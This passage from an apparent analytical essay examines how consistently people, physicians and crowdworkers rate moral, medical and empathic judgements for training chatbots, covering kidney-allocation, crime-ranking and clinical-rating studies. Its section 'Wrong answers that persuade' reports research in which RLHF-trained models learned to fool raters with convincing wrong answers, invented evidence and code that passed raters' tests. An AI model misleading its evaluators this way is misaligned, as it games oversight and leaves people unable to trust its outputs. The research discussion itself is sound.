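1/2 + C(20, 10) / 2^21 = 0.588

where C(20, 10) is 184,756, the number of ways to get exactly ten heads. A coin would therefore score about 59%. The participants' scores on the hard pairs are about two-thirds of the way from there to perfect consistency. With only ten repeats, as in the first study, a coin would score 62%.

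A stability of 86% doesn't mean that people gave the same answer 86% of the time when asked again. Someone who picks patient A 17 times out of 20 has a stability of 85%, but two of her answers chosen at random will match only 73% of the time.

Individuals varied widely around these averages. Scores on the hard pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. More than a third of the recruits in each study were excluded because they gave too few answers. If they were less careful than the others, the averages are slightly too high.

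### Close calls

Boerstler and colleagues looked for why participants changed their answers. Mouse slips were probably not responsible, because in the second study a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Participants weren't rushing either. In the most divisive pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. The amount of information doesn't explain the changes either, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, just like the hard ones, and answers to it were still 99.0% stable.

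The best explanation for the unstable choices in the hard pairs was that the two patients seemed about equally deserving. The researchers used a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, based on her choices, and then calculated her total score for each patient. In the hard pairs, participants' choices tended to be less stable when their scores for the two patients were closer (the rank correlation between the score gap and stability was 0.54).

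This analysis is partly circular because a fifth of the choices used to calculate the weights came from the repeated pairs. A participant who always chose the same patient would therefore have widened the gap between the two scores. But the result is consistent with the slower answers, and with the finding in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* that people changed their minds more often when their first preference was slight.

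A participant who thinks two patients deserve the kidney equally can choose differently each time she is asked without having changed her mind. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would still care which of them was chosen, and that a developer can't just leave out the close calls, because these show most clearly where a person draws the line.

The researchers then checked whether people used the same priorities from one session to the next. They trained a small predictive model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Even for a hypothetical participant who applied one fixed rule perfectly, the models would have agreed on only 88.6%, because a single session doesn't contain enough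 answers to pin down the rule.

Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. The comparison probably understates the difference, because the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and so contained less random error.

People also change their answers about sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must cause one death to prevent several. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, most of them British, about six of these dilemmas, then asked again about a week later. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it". On average, 14% changed sides on each dilemma, with a range of 8% to 20%. About 11% more moved to or from the neutral midpoint. Those who changed sides moved 3.6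 points on average, so most had not just made a small shift around the midpoint. Just over half of the participants changed sides on at least one dilemma.

Few of these changes seem to have come from further thought. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had changed sides before were more likely to change again. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their minds, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

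The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared this with earlier retests of a questionnaire about general moral principles, where correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.82, and concluded that judgements about dilemmas are not unusually unstable. A correlation of 0.66 need not conflict with the near-perfect stability of the easy kidney pairs, because a correlation measures whether people keep the same positions relative to one another. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, those positions barely differ, so the correlation can be low even though almost nobody has changed their answer.

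### Ranking crimes

Legal scholars have often assumed that people's views about just punishment vary too much to be useful. Robinson and Kurzban, in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), tested this by asking people to rank 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment each deserved. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and 0 when there is no agreement. To calculate it, they would add up the ranks that each crime received and see how far apart the totals were:

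W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of people, n is the number of crimes, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each crime's total and the average total. If people rank at random, the totals come out roughly equal and W is close to 0.

People agreed closely when they ranked crimes by how much punishment each deserved. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.95. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) compares this with other ranking tasks. People who judged the brightness of patterns also reached 0.95, but travel magazine readers who ranked eight destinations reached only 0.52, and economists who ranked the top 20 journals in their field reached 0.095.

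The comparison makes the agreement about crimes look more surprising than it is, because people can agree on an order much more easily when the items differ widely. The crimes ranged from stealing a clock radio out of a car to acts of violence, whereas the twenty journals were all leading ones.

The agreement also covered only the order of the crimes, not how many years in prison each deserved. In a second study, Robinson and Kurzban found wide disagreement about offences such as drunk driving, drug use, prostitution and abortion.

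Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2010), in *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)*, objected that people disagree a good deal even about theft and violence. They may disagree about when self-defence excuses an assault, or whether a man may steal a bus ticket from a wealthy passenger to get to his best friend's wedding. Braman and colleagues also argued that only people's agreement about the "core" crimes distinguished them from the rest.

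Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, replied that they had never claimed people agree about every kind of theft or assault, and that the core is by definition whatever people highly agree on. They had written the 24 scenarios using only principles they already knew to be almost unanimous, such as that harming a person is worse than damaging property, or that causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly. They would have expected less agreement if the thief had taken the ashes of the car owner's father instead of a clock radio, because people value ashes differently.

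The definition makes it trivially true that people agree about the core, and a developer can't use it to predict which new questions raters will agree on. In *A Core of Agreement* (2010), Braman, Kahan and Hoffman quoted Robinson and his colleagues' own admission about the scenarios against them, and maintained that judgements of wrongdoing vary significantly between cultural groups.

But the experiment did show that people who accept the same general principles mostly apply them the same way to particular cases, which wasn't guaranteed. This is useful as long as the principles all lead to the same ranking, but they don't settle whether a slight injury caused on purpose is worse than a grave one caused by carelessness. Robinson (2013), in *Disagreements about Justice*, later described agreement breaking down as cases involve factors that depend more on culture and people draw on their own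 values and experience.

### Narrower moral questions

Raters can often agree on whether a case is a moral matter at all, even when they disagree about what someone should do. Developmental psychologists distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. People tend to see a moral wrong, such as mocking a crying child, as more serious than a breach of convention, such as interrupting a speaker. They also tend to think the moral wrong would still be wrong in other places, or if someone in authority allowed it.

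Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked five annotators to each read 242 pairs of short phrases, such as one about comforting a crying child and one about mocking the child. For each pair, the annotators said which was better and scored from 0 to 3 how far the difference was a matter of morality, self-interest, manners, taste or good reasoning. They didn't know which standard the researchers had in mind. Their agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.74 to 0.85.

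The researchers decided in advance to keep a pair only if at least four of the five annotators chose the expected version and the expected kind of standard. They kept 227 of the 242 pairs, so this rule removed few difficult items. Writing each pair to differ by only one standard probably did more to raise agreement. Everyday cases often involve more than one standard. For example, skipping a safety check is unwise even if nobody else is at risk, and it becomes a moral matter too if a colleague could get hurt.

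Another fairly easy question is who gains from a decision. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.92 when they judged which action was better for a particular person in the story, whatever its overall moral quality. It was 0.71 when they judged whether that person played a good, bad or neutral role, and only about 0.32 to 0.36 when they chose which action to take.

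The three annotators could usually tell who would benefit from a decision, but still disagree about whether that person's benefit should come first. Three is a very small sample, and agreement about what to do was likely to be low because the researchers started with dilemmas. But the same people answered all the questions about the same 100 stories, so neither the choice of annotators nor the choice of stories can explain the gap in agreement.

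People may be much worse at judging how widely others share a moral rule. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) analysed data from 2020 in which 100 Americans estimated what proportion of people would agree with everyday rules of thumb, many of them based on advice columns and online confessions. Each of the 400 rules had 50 annotators, and agreement between them (alpha) was −0.032, slightly worse than chance.

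This doesn't prove that the estimates were bad. If most of the rules were about equally popular, alpha would be close to zero even if the annotators often gave the same answer. Still, it gives developers a reason to be cautious about asking raters to guess the public's view. Asking raters for their own views and counting the answers avoids the problem.

### What the easy judgements have in common

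The judgements people made most reliably seldom required them to trade one good thing for another. The better kidney patient was ahead on almost everything. In Robinson and Kurzban's scenarios, nearly everyone accepted the ranking that followed from the principles. Shafiei and colleagues removed the trade-off by telling annotators to set aside the overall morality of the action when judging who benefits.

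People also had the facts they needed. The description of each kidney patient stated how many years of life the patient stood to gain, which a real doctor would have had to estimate. The rater deciding whether the surgeon was negligent does not get such facts. If someone told her that the infection was obvious on the first day and that any competent surgeon would have treated it, her task would be much more like judging an easy kidney pair.

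Asking raters to compare cases probably helps them agree. People who rank crimes need to agree only on which crimes deserve more punishment, not on how severe punishment should be in general. Scores from 0 to 100 depend on both, and two raters who would rank ten chatbot replies in the same order may score them very differently because one is stricter.

Familiarity may matter too. Freiman's *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* describes the psychologist Joshua Greene's advice that people should generally trust their intuitions in everyday situations, but reason more carefully about unfamiliar or controversial cases, especially large institutional problems. This is sensible advice, but familiarity doesn't seem essential for consistency. Few of Boerstler and colleagues' participants can have had any practice allocating kidneys, and they almost never changed their answers on the easy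 pairs.

Researchers often design their items to be easy to judge, so published figures can give a false idea of how raters would do on a chatbot's ordinary output. Boerstler and colleagues wrote some of their pairs to be easy, and Liga and colleagues wrote pairs with one clear difference. Li and colleagues did the opposite for PluriHarms, choosing mostly borderline requests. To find out how often its own raters agree, a developer would need to give them a random sample of the outputs they will judge and report the results for clear and borderline cases separately.

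### Framing effects

A framing effect occurs when people answer the same question differently because it is presented differently. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the first response as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they described the same response as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

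Not every moral question shows such a large effect. The kidney studies allow a check on one kind of framing, the order in which information appears. The researchers kept changing which patient was on the left and which feature came first, so people would have changed their answers if order had mattered much. In the easy pairs of the second study, at most 1% of answers on average went against a participant's usual choice, so order can have had hardly any effect. In the hard pairs, about 12% to 14% of answers did, and order could account for some or none of these.

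Wording seems to matter most where people have no strong reason to prefer either answer. In PluriHarms, rewording requests hardly affected the scores for the harmless Goldman Sachs questions but shifted the whole group's average for the reactor requests. Tversky and Kahneman's options were also closely matched by design, since both would save 200 people on average. The effect of wording therefore has no single typical size that a developer could correct for.

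People may also respond differently to a general question than to a particular case. *Is Desert in the Details?* describes this difference as established and applies it to whether people can deserve more because of good luck. It predicted that people would reject this idea more often when asked about it in general than when asked about a particular individual. A developer could meet the same problem with questions about honesty. A rater might say that a chatbot should never help anyone deceive a friend, then approve of a reply that helps plan a surprise party. Her general answer is a poor guide to her ratings, and it isn't obvious which of the two better expresses her values.

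### From agreement to correctness

If a moral question has exactly one right answer, then whenever people disagree, some of them must be wrong. For the most divisive pair of kidney patients, 52.9% of choices went to one patient and 47.1% to the other, so at least 47.1% of the choices were mistaken. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make the same point about a person who gives incompatible answers to the same question on different days. If people change sides 14% of the time, at least one of the two answers is wrong each time they do, so at least 7% of all their answers are wrong.

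These calculations use disagreement between raters to set a minimum error rate, but they can't set a maximum. In one of the easy pairs, 99.7% of choices went to patient A. The error rate was 0.3% if A was the right choice and 99.7% if B was. Agreement alone therefore can't show that raters are judging correctly.

People may agree on a judgement because they have all noticed the same good reason or because they share a prejudice, so we need some idea of why they agree before we can conclude that the judgement is correct. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention the opinion that a woman should stay at home with her children rather than pursue a career as a scientist. In many places, raters would once have agreed on this and given the same answer a week later.

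Jones and colleagues think that evolution is the most plausible explanation for people's shared views about crime. On their account, people are disposed to acquire these views because this disposition helped their ancestors live in groups. The main alternative they consider is that people learn the views from those around them. Neither explanation shows whether the views are correct, since a belief can help a group survive whether or not it is true.

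Robinson and colleagues argue that people lose respect for the criminal law and become less willing to obey it if it regularly conflicts with what they think is just. Their argument doesn't depend on people's views being correct, and neither does the work of a developer who wants a system to follow the public's values. Agreement among a representative group of raters is direct evidence of those values, but much weaker evidence of what is right.

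People can also agree for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged each of 500 short, clear items from ETHICS, a public collection of moral questions. They agreed on 88.1% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.755. The paper uses the majority verdict as a point of comparison, not as moral truth.

For some items, the annotators also chose one or more reasons from a list of ten principles, including harm, honesty, justice and respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and justice, the overlap is one out of three, or 0.33. The average overlap was 0.42 for everyday wrongs and 0.265 for questions about whether an excuse releases someone from a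 duty.

Some of the difference in annotators' reasons may be a difference in labels. One annotator might say an insult is wrong because it is harmful and another because it is disrespectful, when they have much the same thought. If their reasons really do differ, they are less likely to have all made the same mistake, so their agreement is better evidence that the verdict is right. But it is a worse guide to what they will say about the next case.

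For example, two raters may both mark down a reply that helps a man hide his gambling losses from his wife. One objects because he is lying to her, and the other because she could lose her home. They would probably disagree about a reply that helps him lie about where he bought her birthday present. The reward model learns only from their matching ratings, so it may score the second reply as badly as the first.

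## Judgements that need specialist knowledge or a trained eye

Unlike the people who chose between kidney patients, someone comparing the two answers about the surgeon lacks facts she needs, and she may pick the worse answer for that reason alone. A rater can also have all the facts and still miss the quality she is supposed to judge. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her colleagues leave her out, and it replies that everybody feels left out sometimes. Many readers would find the reply comforting, but a counsellor might notice that it dismisses her problem. No medical or legal fact would settle their disagreement. A developer who wants raters to recognise dismissive replies has to teach them what to look for or use people who already know.

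### Wrong answers that persuade

RLHF can make raters' lack of knowledge more harmful. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that is only convincing, the model can raise its score by becoming more convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. After training, people approved the models' outputs more often, although the outputs were no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for the passages and 18.3% for the programs. Some wrong answers included invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some faulty programs passed every test the raters ran.

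Wen and colleagues could measure the effect because both tasks had answer keys. A developer who asks whether a reply is fair or kind has no answer key, so they would see only that approval was rising.

Developers have long since replaced the models in those experiments, and raters with more time might have caught more of the errors, so the percentages can't be applied to current systems. The incentive remains wherever raters can't check what they read. For medical questions, one remedy is to use raters who know the subject. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a large test of medical answers that relies on physicians' judgements.

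### How far physicians agree

For part of HealthBench, physicians read a conversation with a chatbot and marked whether its reply met a particular criterion, such as one about referring someone to emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, covering 29,511 cases, and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

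Nearly all the cases had only two graders, and physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. At that rate, two graders would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so agreement of 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. HealthBench reports lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones.

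Physicians agree more on some sets of cases than on others. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), their scores agreed 77% of the time on one set of cases and 88% on another set from an emergency department.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency in each physician's own judgement. That overstates the disagreement, because the 81.8% also includes differences in quality between replies, on which both graders may have agreed. Judging by how often physicians split, disagreement makes up about 60% of the variation.

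Some questions produced more splits than others. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged many of the users' questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The rates of disagreement were:

- 13.2% where there was no uncertainty;
- 13.4% where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity;
- 28.0% where the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously.

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when medicine had no firm answer, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should admit this. They disagreed about twice as often when the user hadn't given enough information. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, so this wasn't tested, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists re-examined breast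 biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The question about the surgeon lacks context in this way. The family hasn't said when the first symptoms appeared, and a physician can't know either. Two physicians could make different assumptions about this and choose different answers. Adding the hospital's records might improve agreement more than replacing an ordinary rater with a physician, although Borgohain and Mariathas didn't test this.

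Physicians are still better able to notice what an answer leaves out. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that the replies hardest to grade were often broadly plausible but didn't spell out when to seek emergency care, which drugs to avoid or what follow-up the patient needed. Even physicians disagreed about these replies. An ordinary reader would probably miss the omissions because she wouldn't know what the reply should have included.

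### Recognising empathy

Ordinary people seem likely to judge empathy well without training. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four collections. In each conversation, one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Each collection had its own questions, 21 across the four. Some were about visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice, and others were about feelings, such as whether a reply would make the person feel understood.

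Experts, crowdworkers and language models answered the questions. The experts were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, and all three co-wrote the paper. Most of the crowdworkers' ratings came from earlier studies. The main results use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received a written guide and three examples with expert scores.

Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which treats a near miss on a rating scale as better than a wide one:

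weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Because the differences are squared, a four-point gap between two raters counts as sixteen times as much disagreement as a one-point gap.

The median across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts' median rating and Gemini's, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. The discussion in the 2025 preprint gives the last figure as 0.20, but the 21 values in the preprint's table have a median of 0.33.

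The size of the gap depended on the question, as these examples show:

| Question, in short | Between pairs of experts | Between experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply express warmth or concern? | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Is it relevant to the conversation? | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Does it try to explore the person's experiences? | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Does the supporter shift the focus to themselves? | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.37 |
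| Does the supporter give unsolicited advice? | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Would the reply make the person feel cared for? | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Does the supporter dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.12 |

Crowdworkers had little trouble recognising warmth or relevance. On five of the 21 questions, their agreement with the experts' median rating was at least as high as the agreement between the two experts who agreed least. This comparison slightly favours the crowdworkers, because a median of three ratings varies less than one expert's rating. They did much worse at noticing when someone had dismissed a person's emotions. Gemini also did much worse on that question, where its kappa with the experts was only 0.17.

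Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less about whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings, with a median agreement of 0.29.

### Generous raters and mistaken ones

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions, whereas the experts judged what the supporters had written.

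Generous scoring lowers weighted kappa even when two raters rank the conversations identically. Suppose an expert gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often on a five-point scale, and a crowdworker always scores one point higher. The average squared difference is 1, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.71. For kappa to fall to 0.33, the crowdworker would have to score more than two points higher than the expert every time, which the scale doesn't allow. Generosity therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

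In RLHF, raters often choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. They will still pick the better answer if they are equally generous to both, but they may not if they mistake a dismissive reply for a sympathetic one.

The crowdworkers did seem to make such mistakes. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", and the experts called this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

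In 48% of the conversations in that collection where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker read it as validating or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Part of the contrast comes from the number of raters. Each conversation had three experts but could have up to 11 crowdworkers, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with an odd reading.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training nor averaging closes the gap between crowdworkers and experts, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. In one collection, crowdworkers who had received up to an hour of training with feedback still fell well short of the experts in judging whether a reply explored the person's experiences. But their median kappa with the experts was 0.51, compared with 0.19 to 0.35 for crowdworkers in the other collections. The training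 may have helped, or the questions may have been easier. Telling which would require trained and untrained raters to judge the same conversations.

In another collection, three crowdworkers typically rated each conversation, and their average rating still agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with one another. Averaging more crowdworkers' ratings would have smoothed out more of the odd ones, but the result would have been just as generous.

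### Whose view of empathy counts

Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reported on a study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, in which AI models could judge empathy almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. This is a fair summary if the experts' ratings are the standard.

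In one of the four collections, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. Crowdworkers matched these people's ratings better than the experts did on six of the nine questions. The median kappa was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts.

Who can best judge a reply depends partly on the question. Most questions in this collection were about how far a reply would make the person who had shared the problem feel understood, validated or cared for. Answering them means predicting that person's feelings, on which that person is the natural authority. A question in another collection was whether the supporter used paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding. The answer is in the text, and a reader who knows what a good paraphrase looks like should find it more easily than the person in distress. Of the three standards for a value judgement, the view of the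 person affected suits the first kind of question, and an independent standard suits the second.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers' better match was misleading, because the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may both have given high scores out of politeness. That would bring their ratings together without showing that the crowdworkers understood anyone's feelings. This is quite possible, since weighted kappa can fall a lot when one group scores more generously than another. A fairer test would ignore how high the scores were and check which group's ranking of the replies was closer to the support seekers' ranking. Even 0.33 is low, so neither group was good at telling how a reply had made someone feel.

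A developer may also want something other than replies that feel good. Someone who complains that his sister is avoiding him might feel best understood by a reply that calls her selfish, but be worse off for it a month later. None of the ratings, whether from support seekers, experts or crowdworkers, could reveal that.

The people who receive the replies are the best judges of whether they feel heard. Kumar and colleagues' results give no reason to prefer experts as substitutes for them, so paying communication professors to predict a stranger's feelings looks like a poor use of their training. A developer who wants replies to follow good practice in supporting people does need raters who know that practice.

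### Clinicians and mental-health replies

A reply can make someone who may be suicidal feel understood and still be dangerous, so developers have asked clinicians to judge these conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental-health situations. Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

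OpenAI called this fair agreement. The percentages are not corrected for chance. Kappa, which makes that correction, depends on how many replies the clinicians approved. It would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if they approved half, and about 0.31 to 0.45 if they approved 70%.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much less agreement. Three psychiatrists used the same scoring criteria to rate 360 replies on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than differences between raters or random error, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

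Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different approaches to their work, which Jafari and colleagues summarise as putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, and attending to culture. For example, a psychiatrist who puts safety first might want a chatbot to send someone to a crisis line at once, while one who worries about losing the person's trust might want it to keep talking.

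Interviews are weak evidence of why people gave particular ratings, since Wu's participants gave plausible reasons for choices they had never made. The consistent differences in scores are harder to dismiss. Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed about values and that adding more raters wouldn't resolve this. They are right that it wouldn't, but a group larger than these three would at least show how common each approach is.

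Other clinicians have agreed well on very similar material. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and users whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.77. All three gave the same rating in 74.7% of judgements.

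Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast:

- Bentley and colleagues broke the task into 30 specific items. For instance, a chatbot met the standard for checking on risk if it asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. It failed if it validated the user so much that it might reinforce harm.
- Their clinicians had practised together and received feedback between batches. They also all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may have shared its way of doing things.
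- They read whole conversations, whereas the psychiatrists rated replies to isolated messages.
- If a clinician found no sign of risk, the form automatically marked four of the five ratings as "not relevant". Agreement on that one point could therefore produce agreement on all five, and Bentley and colleagues recalculated alpha to check for this.

Even a high alpha wouldn't settle the psychiatrists' argument. A rubric that rewards a direct question about suicide reflects a position on how a chatbot should handle risk, and clinicians who apply the rubric faithfully will give similar ratings whether or not they agree with that position. Their training helps them spot a veiled reference to suicide that an ordinary rater would miss, but that doesn't mean they should decide how much risk a chatbot may take to keep someone talking.

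### A formula for expertise

The Bradley-Terry formula makes no allowance for who is rating. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, add expertise by multiplying both rewards by a number called beta:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × r_A) / (exp(β × r_A) + exp(β × r_B))

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by one point. A rater with a beta of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and a rater with a beta of 0.2 picks it only 55% of the time. A rater with a beta of 0 chooses at random. The ordinary formula gives every rater a beta of 1, so it predicts that each will pick A 73% of the time.

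Beta depends on the question as well as the rater. A surgeon might have a high beta when comparing answers about infections and a low one for answers about employment law. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore suggest sending each comparison to the rater with the highest beta for it.

They tested this with four simulated teachers who compared the movements of simple simulated robots. When the program chose a teacher at random, a robot learning to walk earned an average reward of 259. When it chose the most expert teacher each time, the robot earned 890. On a pole-balancing task, the reward rose from 396 to 756, although results varied a lot between the five runs. The researchers set the teachers' betas themselves and gave them to the program, whereas a developer with real raters would have to estimate them.

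Estimating beta is difficult because a rater's choices depend only on beta multiplied by the gap in rewards. Someone who picks A 55% of the time may be a poor judge facing a large difference or a good judge facing a tiny one. To tell these apart, the developer needs other raters' choices on the same pairs, or some pairs where the right answer is known.

The formula also implies that enough ordinary raters can replace an expert. If their errors are independent, a majority of about 140 raters who are each right 55% of the time will be right as often as one rater with a beta of 2. This works only because the formula assumes that any rater with a beta above zero is right more often than wrong. If most raters share a mistaken belief, or RLHF has made a wrong answer convincing enough to fool them, a majority of 140 will almost always be wrong.

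Daniels-Koch and Freedman define expertise as how reliably someone judges according to her own preferences, yet their formula uses the same rewards for all raters. That suits robots learning to walk, where everyone can agree on what counts as success. The three psychiatrists may each have judged reliably by their own view of acceptable risk. If a developer fits a single set of rewards to their ratings, the differences between their views will look like random error, and at least one of them may get a low beta simply for disagreeing with the others.

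## Whether anyone is an expert on the moral question itself

The three psychiatrists who scored the same replies so differently all had the clinical training that ordinary raters lack. If they disagreed about how much risk a chatbot may take to keep a suicidal person talking, more medical knowledge won't resolve the disagreement. A developer might then turn to moral philosophers, who study moral questions for a living, but they have argued for decades about whether their training makes their moral judgements any better than other people's.

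### The argument that philosophers judge better

In the mid-twentieth century, several leading philosophers thought that moral philosophers were not experts on moral questions. Singer (2015) discusses three of them in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and can't be true or false, so a philosopher can analyse them but can't make more accurate ones. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. He had earlier compared ethical theory to the mathematics of a golf ball's flight, which doesn't teach anyone to play golf. Bertrand Russell wrote popular books on moral questions, but he considered this closer to preaching than to philosophy.

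Singer challenged this view in 1972 in a short article called "Moral Experts". He argued that philosophers understand moral concepts and the logic of moral argument, and that people who argue without this understanding easily become confused. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, defends a similar position and lists four advantages that Singer had claimed for moral philosophers by 1982:

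- they are better at working out whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises;
- they have a clearer grasp of moral concepts;
- they know more about moral theories and what those theories imply;
- they spend far more time thinking about moral questions.

A rater might mark down a reply that advises a daughter to move her father into a care home, because the rater believes children must look after their parents. A philosopher might ask whether looking after someone means doing it in person, and whether the rater would also object to parents who hire a nanny. The rater may have good answers, but she might never have thought of these questions herself.

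Lohmar's own argument starts with decisions people make for themselves. Someone who is unsure whether to become a vegetarian may spend weeks reading, thinking about similar cases, looking for bias in her own reasoning and talking to friends. She does this because she expects to judge better at the end than she does now; otherwise the effort would be pointless. So people already accept that one person can be a better judge of a moral question than another, at least when the better judge is their own future self.

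Lohmar then imagines giving an average person a philosopher's advantages one at a time. She already knows all the relevant facts, so any improvement must come from something else. First she gets some of the best hours of her week to think about the question. Next she gets the books and articles on it and the skill to assess their arguments. Finally she gets colleagues who raise objections to her view until it can withstand them. If each of these makes her more likely to be right, philosophers, who have all of them, should be more reliable than the average person. Lohmar doesn't claim they are as reliable as doctors or engineers in their own fields.

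Biases could undo these benefits only if they were unique to philosophers and strong enough to cancel out all the extra reflection, which Lohmar thinks is unlikely. A philosopher working alone may collect only the arguments that suit her, but her colleagues will attack them.

### Objections to moral expertise

People can judge a surgeon's skill by counting how many patients recover, but nobody can look up whether a daughter may move her father into a care home. To identify the most reliable moral judges by their results, a developer would already need to know the right answers, which would make the judges unnecessary.

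Lohmar's argument suggests the reply that someone who has thought hard about a decision can often see what was wrong with her first reaction. Perhaps she relied on a false rumour or forgot that her brother would have to pay. She can recognise these mistakes without knowing the final answer, and she could recognise them in another person too.

This is a good reply when the mistake comes from oversight or confusion, but it is less convincing when two people start from different values. I trust my future self's judgement partly because she will mostly share my values. A philosopher may not share them, and years of reflection could make the philosopher's views more consistent without bringing them closer to mine.

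Singer's own work shows the difficulty. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes. Yet most people don't condemn someone who keeps a similar sum that could have saved a child's life in a poor country. Singer argues that these beliefs conflict, but he accepts that people could resolve the conflict either by giving more to charity or by deciding that it is fine to let the child drown. Hardly anyone would choose the second option, but skill in logic isn't what leads them to reject it.

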